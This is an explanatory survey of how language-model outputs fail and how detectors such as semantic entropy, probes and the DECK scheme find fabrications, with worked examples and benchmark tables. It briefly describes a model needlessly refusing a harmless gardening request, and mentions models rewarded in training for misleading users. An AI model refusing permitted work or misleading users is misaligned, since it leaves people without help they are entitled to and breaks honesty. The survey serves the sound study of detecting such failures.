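# Telling apart the ways language model outputs fail: fabrication, off-topic insertion and other types

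## What a failure type is, and how outputs are measured

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which pieces of text are likely to come next and adding one of them. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions this way. Most of their answers are usable, but the bad ones fail in recognisably different ways. For example, one answer may cite a court case that never existed, while another may turn from a cooking question to politics.

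A failure type is a class of bad outputs that share a recognisable pattern, so that the same kind of test can detect them. A test built for one pattern can miss another. For example, asking a model the same question five times can reveal an answer that changes on every run, but not one that is wrong in the same way each time.

### From prompt to answer

Models work on tokens rather than words. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a token as a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, though very common sequences typically get their own token.

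At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that".

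The program then picks a token. Always picking the most probable one (greedy decoding) gives generic and often repetitive text, so the program usually samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Here it would draw "the" in about a third of runs. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the longer text.

Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. The program divides every score by the temperature τ before applying softmax, so the probability of token *i* is exp(*uᵢ*/τ) divided by the sum of exp(*uⱼ*/τ) over all tokens *j*, where *u* stands for the score. In the textbook's example the probabilities move like this:

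| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

As τ approaches 0 the draw turns into greedy decoding, which is what people mean by "temperature 0".

Chat services usually put a system prompt before the user's first message. It gives standing instructions on the model's role and tone, and the user normally doesn't see it. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long, according to Jurafsky and Martin. The model continues the system prompt and the user's text together, so all the probabilities in its answer depend on both. An operator who edits one line of the system prompt can therefore shift the answers of all users at once.

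### Why one prompt gets several answers

Sampling is the main reason outputs vary between runs. Each sampled token becomes part of the text that later tokens depend on, so a small early difference can lead to a different claim. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper, emphasizes this path-dependence. At any temperature above zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions, even if nothing in the context explains the difference.

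Setting the temperature to 0 greatly reduces the variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it, though in theory it should. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models twenty or thirty times each and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0 the result was 0.24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, accessed over the internet, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, an open model run on a local machine. That is about seven and three different texts, respectively, in thirty runs. At temperature 0.7 both models scored 0.99, so nearly every run gave a new text. This is a small, single-author study, and it compares only wording, so an answer that differs by one comma counts as new.

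The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example that adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 returns 0.1. The rounding error would be the same every time if the order never changed, but the order can vary with batch size, the number of users' prompts a server processes together. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that outputs differ primarily because server load, and with it batch size, fluctuates.

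In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities themselves, using four open models on NVIDIA and Huawei processors. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. So at temperature 0, rounding should matter mostly where two continuations are nearly tied. If rounding changes which one the model picks, even once, the rest of the answer can change too.

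Testers often can no longer set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not offer the setting, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists it among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Anyone testing such a model has to accept the randomness and repeat the question. Variation is not in itself a failure, though. In *Validating Formal Specifications*, three runs of GPT-5 on the same task each had a success rate close to 96%, even though the test cases could differ between runs.

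### Six types of failure

The examples in this list are invented.

- A *varying fabrication* changes from one run to the next. The question is who designed a small-town railway bridge. One run gives Edwin Marsh, the next Paul Tierney, the next Anna Holt, each without a hint of doubt.
- A *repeated fabrication* comes out the same every time. Every run gives Edwin Marsh, who had nothing to do with the bridge.
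- An *off-topic insertion* is content that the prompt did not call for and that recurs in answers to unrelated prompts. A request for a bread recipe and a request for help with a spreadsheet both bring back a paragraph on the decline of lighthouses.
- *Detached output* is fluent text with no connection to the source that the model had to translate, transcribe or summarise. A recorded reminder from a dentist comes back as a transcript about a football match.
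- *Garbled text* has stopped making sense as language: "Rinse the of seven lantern, then Tuesday the rice under."
- A *needless refusal* turns down a harmless request. A gardener wants to kill the weeds between some paving stones, and the model declines to help with killing.

A fact-checker would reliably catch only the bridge engineers. The paragraph on lighthouses may be entirely true, the garbled sentence contains no claim to check, and the football transcript might describe a real match. The types can also overlap, since an inserted paragraph may contain fabrications.

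A fabrication is a specific false claim stated without any sign of doubt. The answer "I'm not sure, but it may have been Edwin Marsh" counts as expressed uncertainty instead, although the name is wrong, and so does "I don't know." Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* for keeping such answers apart from confident errors, because an openly doubtful answer prompts the reader to check it and a confident one does not. Also, if doubtful answers count as failures, a detector can score well by picking out phrases like "I'm not sure" without finding a single confident error. Expressed uncertainty still needs its own count, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never fabricate, but nobody would use it.

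### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

Most research on these failures uses the word "hallucination", which has no settled meaning. Kim and colleagues report that in early work it meant text unfaithful to a given source. Later authors extended it to false statements about the world, then to conflicts with instructions or with logic. The strictest definitions require misplaced confidence, but only 35% of the papers Kim and colleagues audited define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. A paper on hallucination may therefore concern detached output, either kind of fabrication, or all of these together with doubtful answers.

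"Confabulation" is more confusing, because two careful definitions of it partly contradict each other. Farquhar and colleagues use the word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. Kim and colleagues use it for confident errors that persist however one rewords the question or changes the instructions or sampling settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if some such change produces the correct answer. If a different seed corrects an error, that error can therefore be a confabulation under the first definition and a semantic illusion under the second.

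| Behaviour over many runs and wordings, with no doubt expressed | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | confabulation | semantic illusion | varying fabrication |
| Always wrong, with a different answer each time | confabulation | confabulation | varying fabrication |
| The same wrong answer each time | not a confabulation | confabulation | repeated fabrication |

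"Fabrication" has no such connotations, and Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred it to the alternatives.

### Consistency, topic shift and calibration

Consistency is how far several answers to one prompt agree in meaning. Measuring it exposes a fabrication that changes between answers, such as a different bridge engineer each time, but misses one that stays the same. Nicholson also measured the overlap in vocabulary between answers (the words that two answers share, divided by all the words that occur in either), which averaged about 0.5 at temperature 0.7. Vocabulary overlap doesn't distinguish a paraphrase from a changed fact. Farquhar and colleagues instead group answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Their measure, semantic entropy, is how widely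 the answers spread over these groups.

A topic shift is a measurable move of the answer away from the subject of the prompt, usually measured with embeddings and cosine similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists, treated as arrows in space. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions. A paragraph about lighthouses should have low similarity to a request for a bread recipe, but this measure does not detect a false answer about the bridge, because the answer is still on topic.

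Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a model attaches "90% sure" to 200 answers. It is well calibrated at that level if 180 of them are correct, and overconfident if only 120 are. The model may state its confidence in words or numbers, or a researcher may compute it from token probabilities. Calibration describes a set of answers, so one wrong answer at 90% doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated model gets 20 of every 200 such answers wrong.

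### Three kinds of access

Which of these measurements a detector can use depends on how much of the model is open to it.

Anyone with an account can test a model using only its output text, by repeating questions, comparing answers and computing embeddings with another model.

Token probabilities also show how close each choice was. A model may spread its probability over many phrasings of one fact, so a low probability for a particular sentence may reflect the choice of words rather than doubt about the fact. Token probabilities are also often unavailable. Posters in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, report an error message that reasoning models do not support them, though one poster did get some from GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, support for such settings differs by model, particularly among the newer reasoning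 models.

Internal activations are the numbers a network computes while producing its output. A researcher can train a small classifier on them to predict whether an answer is correct, as Farquhar and colleagues did for comparison with their own method. The classifier did well on the kind of question it was trained on but worse on other kinds. Activations are available to a model's developer and to anyone running an open model, but rarely to outsiders studying a commercial one. GPT-4 exposed neither activations nor probabilities at the time of their experiments, so Farquhar and colleagues devised a version of semantic entropy that needs only text.

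### Scores, thresholds and rare failures

A typical detector scores each output, with higher scores for more suspicious ones. Researchers often sum up its quality as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen good output. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good outputs score 0.5 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a failure and a good output, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

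Using the detector requires choosing a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. In this example, a threshold of 0.6 catches one failure. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both but also raises a false alarm, an alarm on a good output. AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how many false alarms to expect at the one in use.

It also doesn't depend on the base rate, the share of outputs that fail. But in practice the base rate can determine whether a detector is worth having. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and clears 90% of good outputs, and 1% of outputs fail. Among 10,000 outputs, it catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises false alarms on 990 of the 9,900 good outputs. So 90 of its 1,080 alarms, about 8%, are real. If 20% of outputs fail, 1,800 of the same detector's 2,600 alarms are real, or 69%.

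Experiments tend to resemble the 20% case more than the 1% case, because rare failures are hard to study. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the background passages that came with some of their questions to make the questions harder and provoke more errors. An AUROC from such a test may carry over to everyday use if the everyday failures resemble those in the test, but the share of alarms that are real will not.

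Making the detector stricter helps, but at a base rate of 1%, a detector that still catches 90% of failures would have to pass about 99.1% of good outputs for half its alarms to be real. Another option is to run a second detector of the same quality on the 1,080 flagged outputs. It would keep 81 of the 90 failures and only 99 of the 990 false alarms, which raises the share of real alarms to 45%. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both measure consistency, for example, they will tend to make mistakes on the same outputs, and the second will add little.

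## Fabrications that change when the question is asked again

When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a language model may answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, in one run and "KRAS G12D", a different mutation of the same protein, in the next. The answers differ only because the model samples tokens randomly. Farquhar and colleagues open their June 2024 *Nature* paper with this example, and they designed semantic entropy to detect such errors.

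Farquhar and colleagues deliberately set aside errors that arise because a model learned a common misconception from its training data, was rewarded in training for misleading users, or reasons wrongly in a systematic way. They think it is unhelpful to group these with arbitrary errors, because the mechanisms differ even where the symptoms look alike. As a result, their test misses fabrications that come out the same every time.

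### From ten answers to one number

The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. It samples each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens that covers 90% of the probability, up to a limit of 50, which excludes very unlikely continuations. An eleventh answer, generated at temperature 0.1, represents the model's best attempt. The first ten answers are used to predict whether the eleventh is correct, so the resulting score describes the question more than any single answer.

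Next, the program groups the ten answers by meaning, putting two together if each entails (implies) the other in the context of the question. A separate model judges entailment. For sentence-length answers this was GPT-3.5, which received the question and two answers and had to reply with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The program takes the answers in order and compares each with the first member of every existing group until it finds a match, checking entailment in both directions. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group. Grouping ten answers takes from nine comparisons, if they all agree, to 45, if they all differ.

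The last step turns the groups into a number. If *p* is the probability of a group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The probabilities are then 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the four terms are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230. They add up to about 1.28 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Other groupings give these values:

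| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, divides the result by the logarithm of the number of answers. The score then runs from 0 to 1, and 1.28 becomes 0.56.

The example uses the discrete version of the method, in which *p* is a group's share of the ten answers. The standard version also uses token probabilities. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. To stop long answers from counting as improbable just for their length, Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. They concede that this correction has little theoretical justification, though it has worked reasonably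 well in practice. The program then adds up the corrected probabilities within each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

The entropy measures how much the answers vary, not whether they are true. The discrete version gives 0.33 for nine correct answers and one wrong one, and also for nine identical wrong answers and one correct one.

### Thirty tests and three rivals

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and elementary maths problems. They used six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This gave 30 combinations of question set and model, with 400 test questions per set. They used GPT-4 to grade each low-temperature answer as correct or incorrect against the reference answer.

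| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | spread of the answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | probability of "True" when the model has to judge its own answer | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | spread of the answers over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | correctness as predicted from internal activations | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning helps avoid mistaking differences in wording for fabrication. One question asked which sector of construction covers refineries, power generation and mills. The sampled answers all named the industrial sector, but in different sentences. Naive entropy, which is calculated without the grouping, was high and wrongly indicated a fabrication, while semantic entropy was correctly low.

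For P(True), the model samples several answers, as for semantic entropy. It then receives a list of these answers, followed by its most probable answer, and classifies that last answer as true or false. The score is the probability it assigns to "True". The prompt includes up to 20 solved examples, so this method needs some questions with known answers. Embedding regression, the classifier trained on internal activations, needs many more.

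Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with size, so Farquhar and colleagues say it might become more competitive for very capable models.

The AUROC values count every wrong answer as a failure, including errors that stay the same each time the question is asked. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects varying fabrications. They also conclude that varying fabrications are a main category of error, because embedding regression, which can also detect other kinds of error, scored lower than semantic entropy. This second inference is weaker, since a classifier trained on 400 questions may do badly because it had little training data.

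A system can also use the score to decide which questions to refuse. Farquhar and colleagues ranked the questions by entropy, removed those with the highest entropy and measured accuracy on the rest. When they averaged this accuracy over all possible cut-offs, semantic entropy again beat the other detectors.

### When the grouping fails

Semantic entropy can flag a fabrication even when every sampled answer is right. One test question asked when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service. The model answered "1 October 1998", and the reference answer was 1998. Of the three sampled answers that Farquhar and colleagues print, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into two groups. These three answers alone have an entropy of 0.64. Semantic entropy flagged the answer as a fabrication, while naive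 entropy correctly did not.

A looser rule would avoid this error, but the score could then depend on the order of the answers. Suppose two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Then "1998" matches "1 October 1998". Now add an invented third answer, "3 October 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates join its group and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 October 1998" contradicts it and starts its own group, so the entropy is 0.64.

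Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, criticise this dependence on order and the noise in the entailment judgments. They instead give each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, combining entailment scores in both directions with the cosine similarity of embeddings. An answer can then belong partly to several groups. They report more stable scores, particularly when there are few answers to compare.

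### Splitting a biography into claims

Grouping works best when each answer makes a single claim. Two biographies of the same person may agree on the birthplace and disagree on the career, so they don't clearly belong in the same group or in different ones. Regenerating the text one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the runs may differ only in the order of the facts, with the next sentence about family in one run and about work in another.

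Farquhar and colleagues therefore took the text apart:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the text.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The model that wrote the text answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
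5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Including the original claim in step 4 can change the entropy. Suppose a biography gives Leeds as the birthplace, but the model answers "York" all three times it is asked. The entropy of the new answers alone is 0 because they agree. Adding the original claim makes a group of three and a group of one, which raises the entropy to 0.56.

For the test, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues checked the 150 claims in these biographies by hand and found that 45 were false. They used the looser matching rule because DeBERTa, the small entailment model they chose for this task, tended to miss some matches. GPT-4 often declined to answer the questions. If more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program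 set the entropy to its maximum. In effect, this rule treated GPT-4's doubt when asked again as evidence against a claim it had stated without hedging in the biography.

Semantic entropy had a clearly higher AUROC than an adapted P(True) and than simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the most suspicious 20% of claims had been removed. Farquhar and colleagues trace most of the method's errors to step 2, where the questions sometimes missed an obvious aspect of the claim. The test was small, with 150 claims, and the procedure needs a lot of computation. It generates 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in total, in addition to the questions and entailment checks.

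### Checking one answer against the others

Semantic entropy is one of several self-consistency checks, which compare a model's answers with one another and need no outside source. Another well-known check is SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which measures whether further samples support or contradict one main answer. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that estimates from the samples how likely various word sequences are, then uses those estimates to compute how improbable the main answer is. Other versions test for entailment or ask a language model whether the samples support the answer.

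Semantic entropy and a check for contradiction can disagree when the samples agree with each other but not with the main answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies semantic entropy to single claims by sorting 25 samples into those that entail the claim, those that contradict it and those that do neither. This avoids the need to write questions, but if all 25 samples contradict the claim, they form a single group and the entropy is 0. The claim then appears safe, although a check for contradiction would flag it.

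### Making it cheaper

Sampling five to ten answers per question costs about five to ten times as much as sampling one. Taking fewer samples saves money but is more likely to miss rarer answers. If a model departs from its usual answer in 20% of runs, ten samples will all give the usual answer about 11% of the time, and five samples about 33% of the time.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used a model's activations to predict semantic entropy. For each training question, they recorded the activations behind one answer, sampled ten more answers, computed the discrete semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a probe, in this case a simple classifier called a logistic regression, to predict the label from the activations. Training the probe doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Once trained, it needs only one answer from the model,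 or none, because activations at the last token of the question also predicted the entropy fairly well.

Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe followed the entropy by giving Llama 2 7B background passages that made trivia questions easier. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained with such passages. However, the researchers suspect that on one biomedical dataset the probe benefited from recognising yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they allow fewer answers.

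On unfamiliar kinds of questions, these probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness. For short answers, their AUROC was about 0.08 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. They still did not perform as well as full sampling. *SEReDeEP* (2025) extends the idea to systems that answer from retrieved documents, and cites a loss of only about 10% in precision compared with computing the entropy in full. These methods all require access to the model's activations.

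Another way to reduce computation is to use the token probabilities of a single answer. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step, and take its average and maximum over the answer. They convert both into percentiles among the token entropies of reference answers, multiply the two and take the square root. An answer whose average is at the 60th percentile and whose maximum is at the 99th gets √(0.60 × 0.99), or 0.77.

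The difference between this score and semantic entropy was not statistically significant over 80 combinations of model and dataset. The evaluation used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to test the detector, which may make the score look somewhat better than it is. The score loses power on answers shorter than about ten tokens, and it needs token probabilities.

### Lower scores on newer models

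Semantic entropy has scored below its earlier AUROC of 0.790 on later models. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors under identical conditions, with five sampled answers per question. Semantic entropy's average AUROC on question answering ranged from 0.587 to 0.660 across models. The table compares it with three other detectors: the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT, a semantic entropy probe, and perplexity, which is high when the tokens of a single answer had low probabilities on average.

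| Model | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.625 | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.660 | 0.698 | 0.712 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.666 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.587 | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.729 |

Perplexity, which needs no extra answers, did better than semantic entropy on all four models. The probe, which approximates semantic entropy, also beat it on three of them, by a wide margin on Llama 3.1 8B. Perhaps the probe picks up other signs of error in the activations, or features of the datasets, such as the yes-or-no questions that Kossen and colleagues noticed.

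The gap between 0.79 and these values has several possible causes. Five samples carry less information than ten. The mix of questions also differs, since Li and colleagues included multiple-choice questions and questions with a source passage, while Farquhar and colleagues used neither.

The mix of questions can't be the whole explanation, though, because Villani and colleagues tested all five of the original datasets. Averaging their published scores over those five gives semantic entropy 0.65 on Llama 3 8B and 0.59 on GPT-4o-mini, the discrete version 0.67 and 0.65, and perplexity 0.66 and 0.69. On GPT-4o-mini, the discrete version beat standard semantic entropy on every dataset they tried, so an outsider who can only count answers is at no disadvantage in using it there.

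Some of the decline may come from the grading. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, labeled which answers were wrong, and random mistakes in these labels push every detector's AUROC towards 0.5. Such mistakes don't explain why semantic entropy fell behind perplexity, since both were scored against the same labels.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. Models trained to follow instructions may produce answers with little variety in meaning even when uncertain. If a model doesn't know the capital of Canada but answers "Toronto" in nearly every run, the entropy is close to zero and the error goes unnoticed. This explanation is plausible, but the models in the 2024 experiment had also been trained to follow instructions, so it works only if later training narrowed the answers further. None of these comparisons isolates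 that effect.

The newest models in the two comparisons date from 2025, so neither comparison shows how semantic entropy performs on current flagship models. They do undermine the assumption that it will beat simpler measures on every model. Someone who wants to use it would have to test it on their own model and kind of questions, alongside perplexity where token probabilities are available.

### Other languages

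Most of this evidence concerns English. Datta and colleagues compared detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some of their test questions were simple factual ones that GPT-4o-mini translated from English, and a manual check found about 90% of the translations correct. When asked for the capital of Irion County in Texas, a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but it answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

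Average accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali, a relative drop of 64%. The AUROC of semantic entropy changed by about a fifth as many percentage points, or roughly 0.10. Datta and colleagues take such ratios as a sign that detectors are fairly robust across languages. However, the two scales aren't quite comparable. AUROC's useful range runs only from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect detection), so a change of 0.10 covers a fifth of it.

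Their version of the method also groups answers differently, using embeddings from a multilingual model and counting two answers as equivalent if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.75. Li and Du warn that embeddings can place related but contradictory statements close together. The method might then group answers that name different towns, which would make the entropy too low.

Classifiers trained on internal activations did better than both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT in all five languages, but they needed training examples in each language. On the questions about capitals, a classifier trained only on English examples lost more than 19% of its AUROC in German and more than 34% in Urdu. Semantic entropy needs no training, so it can be applied to a new language without labelled answers if the grouping step works in that language.

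## Fabrications that stay the same every time

Consistency checks such as semantic entropy miss repeated fabrications. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They classed an error as repeated if 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all meant the same as the greedy answer. On science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors than small ones but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their total. Some of these repeated errors might have varied at temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used.

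### Four combinations of consistency and confidence

A wrong answer that never varies may still be detectable from the token probabilities. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) therefore sorts fabrications by how consistent the sampled answers are and how confident the model is, as measured by its token probabilities. High and low values of each give four categories, called Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted.

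Suppose someone asks when the lighthouse at Carrow Point opened. The lighthouse is invented, and let the correct year be 1874. Five wrong answers might look like this in each cell:

| Cell | Years in the five answers | Token confidence | Detectors that should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1861, 1880, 1859, 1892, 1868 | high | consistency check, judge |
| Entrenched | 1861, 1861, 1861, 1861, 1861 | high | judge |
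| Confabulation | 1861, 1880, 1859, 1892, 1868 | low | consistency check, token probabilities, judge |
| Knotted | 1861, 1861, 1861, 1861, 1861 | low | token probabilities, judge |

The last column follows from how the detectors work. A consistency check flags answers that differ, so it misses Entrenched and Knotted errors. A score based on token probabilities flags answers with low confidence, so it misses Entrenched and Drift errors. A judge is a second model that reads the question and answer and rates whether the answer is correct. Its rating doesn't depend on how the first model's answers vary, but it catches the error only if it has learned that 1861 is wrong. Models trained on much the same web text may share a misconception, so Chauhan requires a judge from a different provider for Entrenched errors.

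Drift can occur because most tokens in a full sentence are easy to predict. Five different years can't each have a probability of 0.9, because the probabilities of all possible years add up to at most 1. But if nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the year has 0.20, the average is still 0.91. A Knotted error can arise in the opposite way, when the year stays the same but the model spreads its probability over many wordings. The two measurements are therefore closely linked for very short answers, although Chauhan treats them as independent.

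### Three models and fifteen detectors

Chauhan tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 500 questions from each of four sets. TriviaQA contains trivia, HaluEval contains questions designed to test for hallucination, and PopQA covers both famous and obscure subjects. The questions from SelfAware have no known answer.

Fifteen detectors scored each model's answers. Six were consistency checks, which compared five samples drawn at temperature 1. Five used the model's own probabilities, including P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true. Four were judges: the model itself, the other two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chauhan sorted answers into cells using the consistency check and the probability score that had the highest AUROC for that model and question set.

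The sorting also needs a threshold on each measurement. Chauhan chose each threshold to maximise Youden's J, which is the share of failures a detector flags minus the share of good outputs it flags. A detector that flags everything scores 100% − 100% = 0, even if nearly all answers are wrong.

Llama-3-8B got 205 of 500 trivia questions wrong. The best consistency check flagged 142 of these errors (69.3%) and 58 of the 295 correct answers (19.7%), for a J of 0.496. P(True) flagged 147 of the errors. In 23 cases only the consistency check flagged the error, and in 28 cases only P(True) did. It follows that both flagged 119 errors and both missed 35:

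| Cell | Errors by Llama-3-8B on trivia |
|---|---|
| Confabulation | 119 |
| Entrenched | 35 |
| Knotted | 28 |
| Drift | 23 |

On ordinary trivia, 17% of this small model's errors escaped both detectors. But "low confidence" meant any P(True) below 0.996, so even an answer with a 99% probability of being true counted as unsure.

The thresholds also depend on which answers are in the test. Chauhan set them using four fifths of the answers and sorted the remaining fifth, repeating this until every answer had been sorted once. The cells' shares changed by up to 12.4 percentage points. The largest cell changed in one of twelve cases in the comparisons with outside labels described below.

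### Definitions and tests

Part of this scheme is true by definition. It classes an error as Entrenched when both the consistency check and the probability score miss it, so their failure to catch Entrenched errors is not a finding. For the same reason, as Chauhan acknowledges, any error they disagree on must be classed as Drift or Knotted.

The judges provide a more independent test, since their ratings aren't used to define the cells. If the scheme is useful, a judge should catch errors that the consistency check misses. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, 72% of the disagreements between the judge and the consistency check fell in Knotted or Entrenched, meaning the judge flagged an error that the check had passed.

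For GPT-4o's answers to the same questions, by contrast, 70% of the disagreements fell in Confabulation. The consistency check flags every error in that cell by definition, so a disagreement there means that the judge accepted a wrong answer. The judge missed errors that all three kinds of detector should catch, yet Chauhan counts this as support for the scheme.

A further test used labels that don't come from any detector. Chauhan predicted that questions about obscure subjects would mostly produce Confabulation. Confabulation was the largest cell for all three models, at 38% to 50% of answers, although Llama-3-8B's share was not clearly different from its share on moderately popular subjects. For GPT-4o and Gemini, about 30% of the answers on obscure subjects were Entrenched. Chauhan attributes this to the fixed form of the questions. When asked for an unknown person's occupation, a model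 may repeatedly and confidently give a common answer such as "politician".

The prediction for famous subjects was Entrenched, and this was the largest cell for every model. But only 45 questions were about famous subjects, and the Entrenched shares include correct answers, which also tend to be consistent and confident. Llama-3-8B's 87% may consist largely of questions it answered correctly.

Tan and colleagues tested repeated errors more directly. They gave each detector equal numbers of repeated and varying errors, mixed with the same number of correct answers. The ranges cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets:

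| Detector | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's sharp drop in performance again follows largely from the definition of these errors, which Tan and colleagues selected for their lack of variation. The other rows show that repeated errors were harder for every detector to find, but P(True) and especially the activation classifier still found many of them.

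### Questions without a known answer

The most striking results in *DECK* come from the SelfAware questions. An invented example is "Which song will sell best in 2090?", to which a good response admits that nobody knows. Chauhan classified 92.8% of Llama-3-8B's responses to these questions as confident fabrications, along with 90.6% of GPT-4o's and 88.0% of Gemini's.

Almost all the detectors failed. On GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance, and the AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331. The highest AUROC any detector reached on any of the three models was 0.587. Weighted combinations of detectors reached at most 0.61.

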